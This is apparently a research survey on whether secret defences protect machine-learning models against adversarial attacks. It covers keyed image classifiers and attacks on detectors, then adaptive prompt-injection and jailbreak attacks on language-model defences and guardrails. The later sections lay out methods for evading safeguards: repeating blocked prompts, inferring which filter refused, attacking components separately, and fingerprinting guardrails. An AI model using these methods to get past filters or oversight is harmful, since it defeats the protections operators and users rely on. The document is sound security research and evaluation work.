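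Shumailov and colleagues tested the trap on three networks. It caught between 64% and 92% of the examples that had fooled the network when they came from a crude one-step attack with large changes, but only between 3% and 14% when they came from DeepFool, which searches step by step for the smallest change that works. DeepFool was not adapted to the trap, so even an attacker who didn't know about the trap would usually have succeeded. Changing the key made little difference. With three different keys, the trap caught 1%, 12% and 6% of the DeepFool examples on the digit network. The researchers accept that iterative attacks break the defence, and say they designed it to stop attacks that need little computation and are run at scale.

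The key passes the first test, although changing it requires retraining and a new key leaves the same weakness in place. It is less clear that the key passes the second test. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might try various inputs to work out the restrictions, but did not measure how well this would work. An attacker who has the weights could probably do it offline by running ordinary pictures through the network and noting which limits the activations never cross.

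*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, directly addresses the transfer of attacks between networks. It describes an attacker who buys a cheap home security camera to prepare an attack on a bank vault camera that runs the same network. The key sets the limits on activations and rescales the signals in each layer, so that networks with different keys learn different internal solutions. This worked well on handwritten digits, where an iterative attack that reduced one network's accuracy to 0% left a network with another key at 98%. But on colour pictures, the same attack reduced one small network's accuracy from 90% to 42%, and the detector flagged fewer than 2% of the altered pictures. The attacker in these tests worked from a single network, so an attack prepared on many keyed copies, like the one on MagNet, might do better.

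### Secret scrambling of pixels

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) rearrange the pixels of every picture in a secret order and train the classifier on the scrambled pictures. The order is the key, and each classifier has its own, so each self-driving car, for example, could have a different one. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 positions, and the number of possible orders has more than 1,900 digits, so nobody could try them all. The defence reduced the error rate under attack from 92–100% to 9–18% on handwritten digits, and from 61–100% to 12–28% on pictures of clothing.

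Taran and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole method except the key. But they generated the adversarial examples on ordinary classifiers trained only on unscrambled pictures, and they report no attack that used a copy of the defended classifier with a different key. The experiment is therefore much closer to a test against an attacker unaware of the defence than the threat model suggests. The scrambling is also hard to use on larger pictures, because it destroys the spatial patterns that image networks rely on.

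In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) found that a network using the full scramble correctly classified only 65% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 10% of those in ImageNet, a much larger collection. Their own scheme keeps more of the structure by dividing the picture into small blocks and transforming every block in the same secret way. One version shuffles the numbers in a block, another inverts half of them, and a third encrypts half of them. With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures was between 92% and 93%, compared with 95% without the defence.

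AprilPyone and Kiya argue that their key passes both tests of Carlini and colleagues. The defender can replace the key by retraining the model, and they say that nobody can extract it from the model or the training data. They then tried to find the key, assuming that the attacker had the weights. Their search started from a random key and repeatedly swapped two of its entries, keeping each swap that made the stolen network more accurate. The table gives the number of possible keys and the success rate of an iterative attack with a random key and with the key this search produced.

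| Version and block size | Possible keys | Success with a random key | Success after key search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, 4 by 4 | about 10⁶¹ | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Inversion, 4 by 4 | about 3 × 10¹³ | 4.6% | 77.8% |
| Encryption, 4 by 4 | about 3 × 10¹³ | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Inversion, 16 by 16 | about 10²²⁹ | 99.0% | not reported |

The inversion key fails against an attacker who has the model's weights. AprilPyone and Kiya point out that searching for the key is impossible without the weights, but a gray-box attacker has them by definition. Larger blocks allow vastly more keys, which makes the right one harder to find. More surprisingly, the last row shows that with 16 by 16 blocks the attacker could still succeed almost every time with a wrong key.

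The shuffling version resisted attack until Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) bypassed it in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*. Their attacker has the weights and the training data but not the key. The attacker puts a new network in front of the stolen classifier and trains only that network until the two together classify ordinary pictures correctly. The new network replaces the secret shuffle without having to reproduce it. The attacker can then compute gradients through both networks, make adversarial examples, and send them to the real system. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 0%.

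Taran and colleagues had considered a trained bypass of this kind and dismissed it because their attacker could not observe the scrambled picture. The attack by Rusu and colleagues required access to the weights but not to the scrambled picture. It also made no queries to the defended system, so limiting queries would not have stopped it.

### Why an attack can succeed without the key

A nearly correct key to a good cipher is as useless as any other wrong key, but a wrong key to a keyed classifier can still partly work. Rusu and colleagues found this with their own defence, LINAC, which fits a small network to each picture, starting from a state set by a secret 64-bit key, and gives the classifier that network's internal activations instead of the pixels. With the correct key, the classifier was right on 93% of ordinary pictures. Across 100,000 random keys, its accuracy averaged about 30%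 and reached 57% with the best key, whereas guessing among ten classes would give 10%. When changing one entry of a key makes it work slightly better or worse, an attacker can improve the key step by step, as AprilPyone and Kiya's search did.

Transfer has a more basic cause. Whatever the key, the defended system has to give ordinary pictures their correct classes, or nobody would use it. Systems with different keys therefore learn the same task, usually from the same data, and may make the same mistakes. If cₖ is the classifier defended with key k, and c*(x) is the true class of x, then secrecy protects the system only if the probability

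Pr[cₖ(x′) ≠ c*(x)]

over randomly chosen keys stays low for every altered picture x′ that the attacker can find. Because the design is public, the attacker can draw keys, train a copy for each, and look for a picture that fools them all. Neither test for a legitimate secret covers this. A key can be easy to replace and impossible to extract, and the attacker may still not need it.

The success of a transferred attack depends heavily on which network was used to make the adversarial examples. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022) attacked a network that used block-wise shuffling with 4 by 4 blocks. Examples from a similar network with a different key succeeded at most 26% of the time, but examples from an ordinary, undefended network succeeded up to 99% of the time. The less informed attack did far better, the reverse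 of what happened with MagNet. This may be partly because Tanaka and colleagues enlarged the pictures sevenfold before shuffling them, so each 4 by 4 block covered less than one pixel of the original and the shuffle changed little that mattered. With 16 by 16 blocks, success from the ordinary network fell to 56%. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) builds on pixel shuffling and cites the low transfer between different keys, but that is weak evidence of robustness when examples from an undefended network can succeed almost every time.

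Testing LINAC with attacks from a single source greatly overstated its robustness. With changes of at most 8/255 per colour value, adversarial examples from an ordinary network left its accuracy at 82%. Combining attacks from 23 different networks reduced this to 37%, and the trained bypass reduced it to 35%, all without the key. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that LINAC is robust, and a better attack could lower the figure again. They are persuaded by a theoretical argument from Garg and colleagues (2020) that computational difficulty could protect a classifier even where adversarial examples exist, much as it protects a cipher, but in 2022 they still considered building such a classifier for images an open problem.

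## How an attack changes once the defence is known

### Two sets of inputs

Suppose an attacker wants to alter a picture x so that a model h misclassifies it while a detector d lets it through. Let F be the set of permitted alterations that fool the model, and P the set of alterations that pass the detector. The attack needs a picture that belongs to both sets, so it has to come from the overlap:

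F ∩ P = {x′ : D(x, x′) ≤ ε, h misclassifies x′, and d(x′) = 0}

An attacker who doesn't know about the detector picks an input that fools the model (a member of F) and succeeds only if it also happens to pass the detector (and so lies in P). An attacker who knows the detector searches directly for inputs that do both. Hiding the detector makes these inputs harder to find but doesn't change how many there are.

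Suppose there are 1,000 permitted alterations of one picture. The model misclassifies 200 of them, and the detector flags 196 of those, so four fool the model without being detected. An unaware attacker who picks one of the 200 at random succeeds 2% of the time, and an evaluator who tests only this attacker will report that the detector catches 98% of attacks. A fully informed attacker runs the model and the detector privately, finds one of the four, and always succeeds. A partly informed attacker trains a surrogate detector and picks at random from the alterations it passes. If the surrogate passes five of the 200 and the real detector passes three of those five, this attacker succeeds 60% of the time.

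An unaware attacker can partly make up for not knowing the defence by trying more pictures. With 32 different pictures from F, the attacker has a better than even chance of getting at least one through. The defender can stop all these attackers only by changing the sets. For example, if a better detector flags all 200 pictures in F, the overlap is empty and knowing the detector doesn't help.

In practice nobody can list the sets, because even a small picture has too many permitted alterations. Attackers search with gradients instead, and a search can miss an overlap. So an informed attack that fails is weaker evidence for a defence than it may seem.

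An input transformation g rejects nothing, so here P instead means the altered pictures that the model still gets wrong after g has changed them. An informed attacker can then ignore F, because the service only computes h(g(x′)) and it doesn't matter whether the model would have misclassified x′ itself.

### Image transformations and gradients that seem to be missing

Guo and colleagues criticised earlier defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle and wanted transformations that would still work against an attacker with some information about the defence strategy. They tested five on ImageNet: JPEG compression, rebuilding the picture from clean patches, rebuilding it from a random selection of its own pixels, averaging the model's predictions over 30 random crops, and reducing every colour value to 3 bits.

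The result that the best defences stop 60% of gray-box attacks comes from tests on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Without a defence, three of the four attack methods fooled the network almost every time, and the fourth fooled it on 80–90% of pictures. With random crops, the network classified 40–60% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 76% of ordinary pictures. With the two rebuilding methods, it classified 30–40% of the attacked pictures correctly.

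They also retrained networks on transformed pictures, which gave an early measurement of how much partial knowledge helps an attacker. One network was trained on pictures rebuilt from clean patches. When the attacker used the ordinary network to prepare the attack pictures, the retrained network classified at least 64% of them correctly under each of the four attacks. When the attacker had the retrained network's weights, accuracy fell to 31% under the most damaging attack. The attacker knew nothing about the rebuilding step in either case, so access to the weights alone roughly halved the accuracy that remained under attack.

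Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of the rebuilding methods to their randomness and their use of steps with no useful gradient. These properties seemed to prevent even an attacker with full knowledge from working backwards through the methods. Athalye and colleagues found a way round each one.

Reducing colours to 3 bits shows why a gradient can be useless. Each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves to the nearest of eight levels. A pixel at 0.53 becomes 0.57, and so does a pixel at 0.51. A tiny change to the pixel therefore usually changes nothing in the output, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. Athalye and colleagues solve this with an approximation. Since g(x) is nearly equal to x, the attacker can pretend that g changes nothing when computing the gradient:

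∇ₓ h(g(x)) at x′ ≈ ∇ₓ h(x) at g(x′)

The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Run the real transformation on the current picture x′ to obtain g(x′).
2. Give g(x′) to the model and compute the gradient of the loss there.
3. Use that gradient as if it belonged to x′, and change x′ slightly in the direction it indicates.
4. Bring x′ back within the permitted distance if it has gone too far.

Suppose the gradient at 0.57 indicates that a darker pixel would raise the loss. The attacker lowers the original pixel from 0.53 to 0.51, but the transformation still outputs 0.57. The next step lowers the pixel to 0.49, which the transformation changes to 0.43. The pixel has changed by 0.04, but the model's input has changed by 0.14. Individual steps are often slightly wrong, so the attack needs more of them than usual. The attacker should use the approximation only for the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues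 also used it in place of the difficult step while running the model, the attack became much weaker or failed.

Randomness needs a different remedy. If the service draws a transformation t for each picture, a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker therefore tries to raise the average loss over all possible draws, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

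∇ₓ E[J(h(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ J(h(t(x)), y)]

Here E is the average over random draws, J is the loss and y is the correct class. At each step the attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient for each, and moves in the average direction. Changes that help with only one draw tend to cancel out, while changes that help with most draws accumulate. Against another randomised defence, ten draws per step were enough.

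Averaging defeated the random crops, and the approximation defeated colour reduction and JPEG compression. Defeating the two rebuilding methods required both. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% at a distance where the strongest defences had kept more than 60%, and the model always gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. Athalye and colleagues used a different network, InceptionV3, but first confirmed that the original results held on it.

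Most of this change must have come from knowing the defence, because the attacker has to run g at every step and can't do so without knowing what it is. But Athalye and colleagues also ran their attacks for more steps, between 100 and 10,000, compared with 5, 10 or 100 for the iterative attacks in the original tests. Neither paper reports a much longer attack by someone unaware of the transformation, so the effects of knowledge and extra steps can't be separated exactly.

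An attacker who knows the defence can still fail by using a poor method. Athalye and colleagues also examined a defence by Xie and colleagues that resizes and pads each picture at random. Its designers had attacked it with full knowledge, but they prepared pictures against only a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on the whole range of patterns as computationally impossible. With the same knowledge, Athalye and colleagues attacked the whole range by averaging over random draws and reduced accuracy to 0%.

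Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences, seven of which relied on missing or misleading gradients. Their new attacks completely defeated six of those seven and partly defeated the other. With the stronger of the remaining two defences, a form of adversarial training, the model still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model and the defence.

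### Fooling a classifier and a detector at once

In their study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner had to find pictures that fool two networks together. Their basic attack on a classifier looks for the closest picture that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ is small when the chosen class has the highest logit, and c sets how much that matters compared with staying close to x. Adding a detector means finding a new ℓ. For a detector by Gong and colleagues, a separate network whose score s(x) is positive for suspicious inputs, Carlini and Wagner merged both networks into one function G. It keeps the classifier's m logits and adds an extra class, "adversarial":

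G(x)ᵢ = z(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, m

G(x)ₘ₊₁ = (s(x) + 1) · maxⱼ z(x)ⱼ

Suppose the logits for panda, gibbon and dog are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. If the detector flags the input with a score of 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 2.0 = 3.0 and wins. If the score is −0.5, the extra class gets only 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0, and panda wins. This assumes that the highest logit is positive. So whenever G outputs "gibbon", the classifier has made the mistake and the detector has not flagged the input. The attacker can therefore treat G as an ordinary classifier and use the existing attack. The multiplication keeps the extra logit on a similar scale to the others. Otherwise, no single value of c would work well throughout the search.

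The combined attack succeeded every time against Gong's detector, which had caught 98% of attacks by an attacker unaware of it. The attack had to alter the images slightly more, with an average L2 distance from the originals of 2.31 instead of 2.05.

A very similar detector by Grosse and colleagues has the extra class built in, because its designers retrained the classifier to recognise adversarial examples as a class of their own. The attacker can therefore attack it directly, without constructing G. Carlini and Wagner tested it on handwritten digits with all three grades of attacker:

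- The unaware attacker used the original classifier, and the defended one detected 98.5% of the attacks. It classified about half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% succeeded.
- The fully informed attacker succeeded 100% of the time, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.
- The partly informed attacker trained a surrogate on one half of the training data while the defender used the other half. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

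The attacker who didn't know about the defence almost never picked a picture in the overlap between the two sets. But for every digit tested, the overlap contained a picture about 10% further away. Anyone who saw only the 98.5% figure would have wrongly concluded that the overlap was almost empty.

The partly informed attacker needed a larger average distance, 5.3. Very little of the increase was due to the defence, since the same surrogate attack on an undefended classifier already needed 5.1. The increase came mainly from the attacker not having the model's weights, which were also hidden because Grosse's detector and classifier are one network.

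A detector by Metzen and colleagues gives a cleaner gray-box result, because it is a separate network that reads the classifier's internal activations. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker the classifier but only a surrogate for the detector. On handwritten digits, 84% of the pictures that fooled the surrogate also fooled the real detector, so hiding the detector's parameters stopped about one attack in six. With 28% more distortion, the attacker's success rate rose to 98%.

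Sometimes an attacker needs to know only one fact about a defence to evade it. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial digits have an unusual statistical pattern, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the edges of the images. In the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the border of an image is nearly always black, and an ordinary attack brightens it slightly. An attacker who knows that a detector relies on this pattern can avoid brightening the border and so evade detection.

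Hiding the defence seemed to matter more for a detector by Feinman and colleagues. The detector runs a picture through the network 30 times, randomly switching off different parts each time (a technique called dropout), and flags the picture if the predictions vary too much. It caught 75% of the digit pictures and 95% of the colour pictures from an attacker who didn't know about the detector.

Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack used a combined function like G, and the detector still caught 60% of the results. The function mixed two quantities on very different scales, so no value of c worked well. They then dropped it, sampled several versions of the network with different parts switched off, and looked for a picture that fooled every version. This succeeded 98% of the time. The average distance for digits rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people start to notice the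 changes. For colour pictures it rose fivefold, but the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

When the attacker lacked the network's weights and had only a surrogate trained on different data, success fell from 98% to 90%, and 15% more distortion restored it to 98%. A gray-box attacker has the weights, and there is little else to learn about the detector, which runs the same network repeatedly with dropout and compares the variation in its outputs with a threshold. Keeping the detector secret would therefore help only if the attacker had not thought of dropout.

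Much of the drop in detection also came from stronger attacks that used no knowledge of the detector. Six of the ten detectors proved much less effective than their designers had believed when Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general attack on the classifier alone. Metzen's detector, for instance, caught 99% of crude attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the stronger ones and flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

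### SHIELD with progressively better-informed attackers

Cornelius and colleagues measured how much each level of knowledge helps an attacker against SHIELD, the defence that combines random JPEG compression with a vote. The four voting networks have the same architecture, but each learned from pictures compressed at a different setting. The researchers attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, changing no colour value by more than 16 out of 255, and tried to make SHIELD choose the class that had initially seemed least likely.

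| What the attacker has | SHIELD's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack takes place | 63.3% |
| The architecture only | 38.1% |
| The architecture and the defence with its settings, but no weights | 21.4% |
| The same, plus the weights of one of the four networks | 20.3% |
| Everything | 1.7% |

SHIELD's accuracy fell by 16.7 percentage points, from 38.1% to 21.4%, when the attacker knew about the defence. But the informed attacker also trained four surrogate networks on compressed pictures, while the unaware attacker used one ordinary network. Cornelius and colleagues repeated the informed attack with fewer surrogates, and with only one, accuracy was 30.3%. This suggests that a little under half of the loss came from knowing about the compression and the rest from using more surrogates.

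Knowing the remaining weights made a much larger difference, reducing accuracy from about 20% to almost nothing. An attacker with none of the weights could cause errors but never obtained the chosen class, while one with all of them obtained it for 64.3% of pictures. Retraining the four networks from scratch, so that they had less in common, reduced this to 48.9% even though the attacker still knew everything.

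None of these attackers had the weights without also knowing the defence, so the comparison does not show how much a company using a public model would gain by hiding a defence like SHIELD.

During the study, one of the researchers found by accident that pictures prepared for SHIELD fooled a reimplementation of it but not the version its developers had released. The released code also cropped the edges of every picture, which the developers' own attacks had not allowed for. When the researcher removed the crop, the same pictures fooled the released version too. Further tests showed that the crop had contributed much of SHIELD's reported robustness. This hidden step had protected SHIELD from someone who knew the rest of the design in detail, but only until that person looked into why the attack had failed.

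### Knowledge and effort in attacks on language models

Defences for language models can fail in the same way. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for retrieval systems, which look up documents and pass them to a language model. The attacker had read the defence's specification, so they reused poisoned text from earlier work but left out a string that one layer relied on to recognise an attack. They ran no optimisation and sent no queries to a model.

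In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of the defences add protective instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on known attacks, filter suspicious text, or rely on information the attacker supposedly lacks. Their designers had mostly tested them with fixed collections of old attacks, or with general attack programs that took no account of the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. The filter PIGuard did better than most, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time.

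These attackers had two advantages over those in the old tests. They could take the design of the defence into account, and in some experiments the attacking model received the methods section of the paper that proposed it. They also had far more computation and many attempts, and revised each attack after seeing the result. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could withstand a determined attacker, so they did not set out to separate the effects of the two advantages. But they ran the same automated search on models with no added defence, which helps to separate those effects.

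The table compares a fixed attack with this search on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an AI agent reads text an attacker may have planted. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and MELON is a detector. The search could send at most 800 queries per task, and the last column counts only the tasks where it succeeded.

| Added defence | Model | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
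|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

With no added defence, success on GPT-5 Mini rose from 0% to 75%. The attacker had no separate defence to know about, so the increase came from the search. It is therefore hard to attribute much of the rise from 0% to 71% with MELON to knowledge of MELON. Some defences in the table remained partly effective. PIGuard reduced the search's success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71% and more than tripled the typical number of queries.

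MELON is the only defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked both with and without knowledge of it. It runs the model twice, once with the user's real request and once with a secret dummy request to summarise the same material. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON treats the material as containing planted instructions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON, and 95% when the attacker had the paper and the implementation.

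Effort raised the attack success rate by 53 percentage points and knowledge raised it by 19. The defender may care more about how many attacks still fail. Effort cut that share from 77% to 24%, a factor of about three, and knowledge cut it from 24% to 5%, a factor of nearly five, so knowledge mattered more by this measure. These figures come from a single defence on a single model. The attacker in the middle case also had some indirect information about the defence, because the search received feedback from the defended system and could adjust to MELON without knowing what it was.

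Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The organisers hid the names of the models and did not tell participants that defences might be in place. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Participants collectively beat every defence without knowing about it, but a defence could still make each attempt far less likely to work. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. The contest had no group that knew about the defences, so its results don't show how much smaller that difference would have been if participants had known how MELON worked.

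Later studies have found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. These figures are for a small model, Qwen3-4B. On another model, the gap was 11.5 points. The attacks may have been weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues, or the defences may have been better.

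*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports on attackers trained separately against each target, which fooled undefended models nearly every time. On the model GPT-OSS-20B, the defence that did better against fixed attacks let through 57.4% of these adaptive attacks, while the other let through 37.0%. Choosing between them using fixed attacks would therefore have favoured the defence that was weaker against adaptive ones. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) still tests only attackers who are unaware of the defence, though it also describes attackers who know that it exists or know its exact rule.

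For a few defences the overlap may really be empty. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because planted instructions arrive too late to change the plan and the attack would have failed in most of their chosen scenarios. Such systems suit only a limited range of tasks, however. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that even an attacker with full inside information could not achieve one specific goal, which was to make the system authorise an action. That test covered only 30 scenarios with ten attempts each, but an exhaustive check of the mechanism gave the same result.

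The most recent evidence on effort comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper in which teams of AI agents shared notes while searching for a successful prompt injection. The researchers switched off all external defences for the Gemini models, leaving only the models' own training to protect them. The agents attacked 100 scenarios, with up to 320 queries for each.

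When the attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a defending copy of the same model withstood 150 queries in 73% of scenarios. This fell to 61% when the attackers could read the defender's private reasoning. When the attackers ran on the more capable Gemini 4 Argon and the reasoning stayed hidden, the figure was 34%, or 10% if they could use all 320 queries. As the defender, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries, or 92% of them when the attackers could see its reasoning. Against attackers running on Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted 87% within 150 queries and 66% within 320. In these tests, seeing the defender's reasoning helped attackers less than running on a more capable model did, though seeing a model's reasoning is different from knowing the design of a defence.

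Attackers can also gain knowledge through repeated attempts. In another test by Kurakin and colleagues, the Gemini 4 Argon attackers began without any record of successful strategies. When they could not build one, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 queries in 35% of scenarios. When they could record what had worked and use it in later scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 queries in only 5%.

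## Discovering a hidden safeguard by querying it

An attacker who can query a protected service learns something about its safeguard from every response, including refusals. Even an attacker who ignores this information can keep trying until one attempt gets through.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a filter stops 98% of attempts, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

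1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is about 64% for 50 attempts and 95% for 150.

Measured success usually grows more slowly than this. The table below compares five results with the formula. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, also for prompt injection, come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last two rows come from *Depth, Not Breadth*, in which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests on the open model Gemma-2-9B. LlamaGuard 3 is a separate classifier that screens requests, and SAGE is a defence that tells the model to assess each request itself before answering.

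| Target | Success of one attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B with LlamaGuard 3 | 4.4% | 100 | 10% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B with SAGE | 0.2% | 100 | 12% | 18% |

The main reason for the gap is that some requests are much easier to get through than others. Suppose half of all requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 2%, but after 150 attempts each, only about half of the requests have succeeded, instead of the 95% expected if every request had a 2% chance per attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes this pattern for both jailbreaks and mathematics problems. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially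 for a single request, but the average of that chance over many requests shrinks much more slowly.

How much an attacker gains by repeating a blocked prompt also depends on whether the safeguard's verdict can change. LlamaGuard 3 let through about twenty times as many single attempts as SAGE, yet a similar number of requests eventually got past each of them. A separate classifier with fixed settings always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so repeating the prompt gains nothing. SAGE's verdict is part of the model's generated text, which is partly random, so the verdict can change with each attempt. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend screening requests with a separate, deterministic check. This helps much less if the attacker varies the prompt. On another model, a classifier-based filter let through 13 of 100 requests when the prompt stayed the same and 57 when it changed with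 each attempt.

People can overestimate the protection from stacked filters by assuming that the filters fail independently. If they did, two filters that each stop 90% of attacks would together stop 99%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards around one model and found that they tended to fail on the same requests. Differences in request difficulty explained 71% or 83% of the association between pairs of safeguards, depending on the statistical method. Four of the seven let the model's own response through for nearly every adversarial prompt, so they added almost no protection in that test.

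The formula can also underestimate an attacker, because it assumes that attackers learn nothing from failed attempts. The agents that Kurakin and colleagues tested did much better when they could keep a record of what had worked.

### Finding out that a safeguard exists and which part refused

An attacker who queries a service may learn that a safeguard exists, which component refused a request, and how that component decides. In a gray-box setting, the first is the easiest to learn, because the attacker can run the same prompts on their own copy of the model and compare the results. If the copy regularly answers requests that the service refuses, something has been added to the service, but the attacker can't tell from this comparison whether it is a filter, a hidden system prompt or private fine-tuning.

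The form of a refusal can help show which component produced it. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) note that a classifier may trigger a fixed message, whereas a model's own refusals usually vary in wording. Response times can also show whether an early or a late component stopped the request.

McKenzie and colleagues classify attackers on a layered system by two kinds of access. One is separability, or how far the attacker can deal with the components individually:

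- With separable access, the attacker can send inputs directly to each component. This can happen in part when a company also sells its filter as a moderation service.
- With semi-separable access, the attacker can query only the whole system but can tell which component blocked a request.
- With inseparable access, the attacker sees only the overall result.

The other is opacity, or how much each component reveals, from a bare "accept" or "reject" (black-box) to scores and gradients (white-box).

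McKenzie and colleagues point out that an attacker with fully separable access, who can run the model alone, has no need to get past its filters. The same applies to anyone who wants harmful text from a model with public weights, since they can run it without the service's safeguards. A gray-box attacker still has a reason to attack the service if the aim is prompt injection, because the target is then an application that somebody else is using.

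Knowing which component refused lets an attacker work on one component at a time. Suppose an attack needs a separate part for each of three components, and one candidate in 100 works for each part. An attacker who sees where each attempt failed needs roughly 100 tries per part, or 300 in all, while one who sees only the overall result has to get all three parts right at once, which takes roughly a million random tries. Real components are less independent than this. In the *STACK* experiments, the parts of the attack that fooled the classifiers also made the model's answers less useful.

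Those experiments used the open model Qwen3-14B, with one classifier screening the request and another the answer. The researchers set the classifiers strictly enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which they admit is too many for most real services. The test requests concerned weapons and other means of severe harm.

The best existing attack, which was not adapted to the classifiers, succeeded on 0% of these requests. When the attacker could see which component had refused, the new attack succeeded on 71%. It took 507 hours of computing on H100 chips and cost about $1,000. A version developed on the attacker's own stand-in system succeeded on 33%, took 15 hours and cost about $30. These totals exclude the considerable cost of earlier trial runs.

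The attacker who reached 71% could see which component refused and could also query the target while developing the attack. The attacker who reached 33% worked on a different system, so the difference between the results does not measure the value of seeing which component refused alone. To save time, the researchers also chose the best candidates for the 33% attack by checking them against the target's individual components, which helped the result. They think an attacker could instead test candidates on the complete system, but they did not try this. The transferred attack would also fail against a service that checks an answer while the model is still writing it.

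The more successful attack needed no unusual access. At the time, the interface to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 showed which component had blocked a query, and outsiders could infer this for OpenAI's GPT-5 by comparing successive responses. McKenzie and colleagues found vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking their components separately.

They recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the model word the classifier's refusals too. To hide differences in response time, a service could run every component even after one has flagged the request. But the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues would lose its saving in computation if every exchange went through both stages.

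### Identifying and copying a guardrail

Many services use a published guardrail, the usual name for a filter on a language model's inputs or outputs. An attacker who identifies the guardrail can download it and study it in full. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, test for a particular guardrail with about fifty harmless prompts that this guardrail wrongly flags and others usually accept. The attacker needs a copy of the suspected guardrail but only query access to the service, and the signal is how often the service refuses. They convert this into a match score:

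MS = (min(r, r₀) / r₀)²

Here r is the share of test prompts that the service refuses and r₀ is the share that the suspected guardrail flags when run alone. If the guardrail flags 90% of the prompts and the service refuses 45%, the score is 0.25. A score above 0.5 counts as a match.

The researchers looked for four open guardrails, WildGuard and three versions of LlamaGuard, in services they had built. For each of two language models, they built one service with no guardrail and ten with different ones. The test was right every time, whether the guardrail checked requests or answers. It was also right in 36 more services that covered every combination of six input and six output options.

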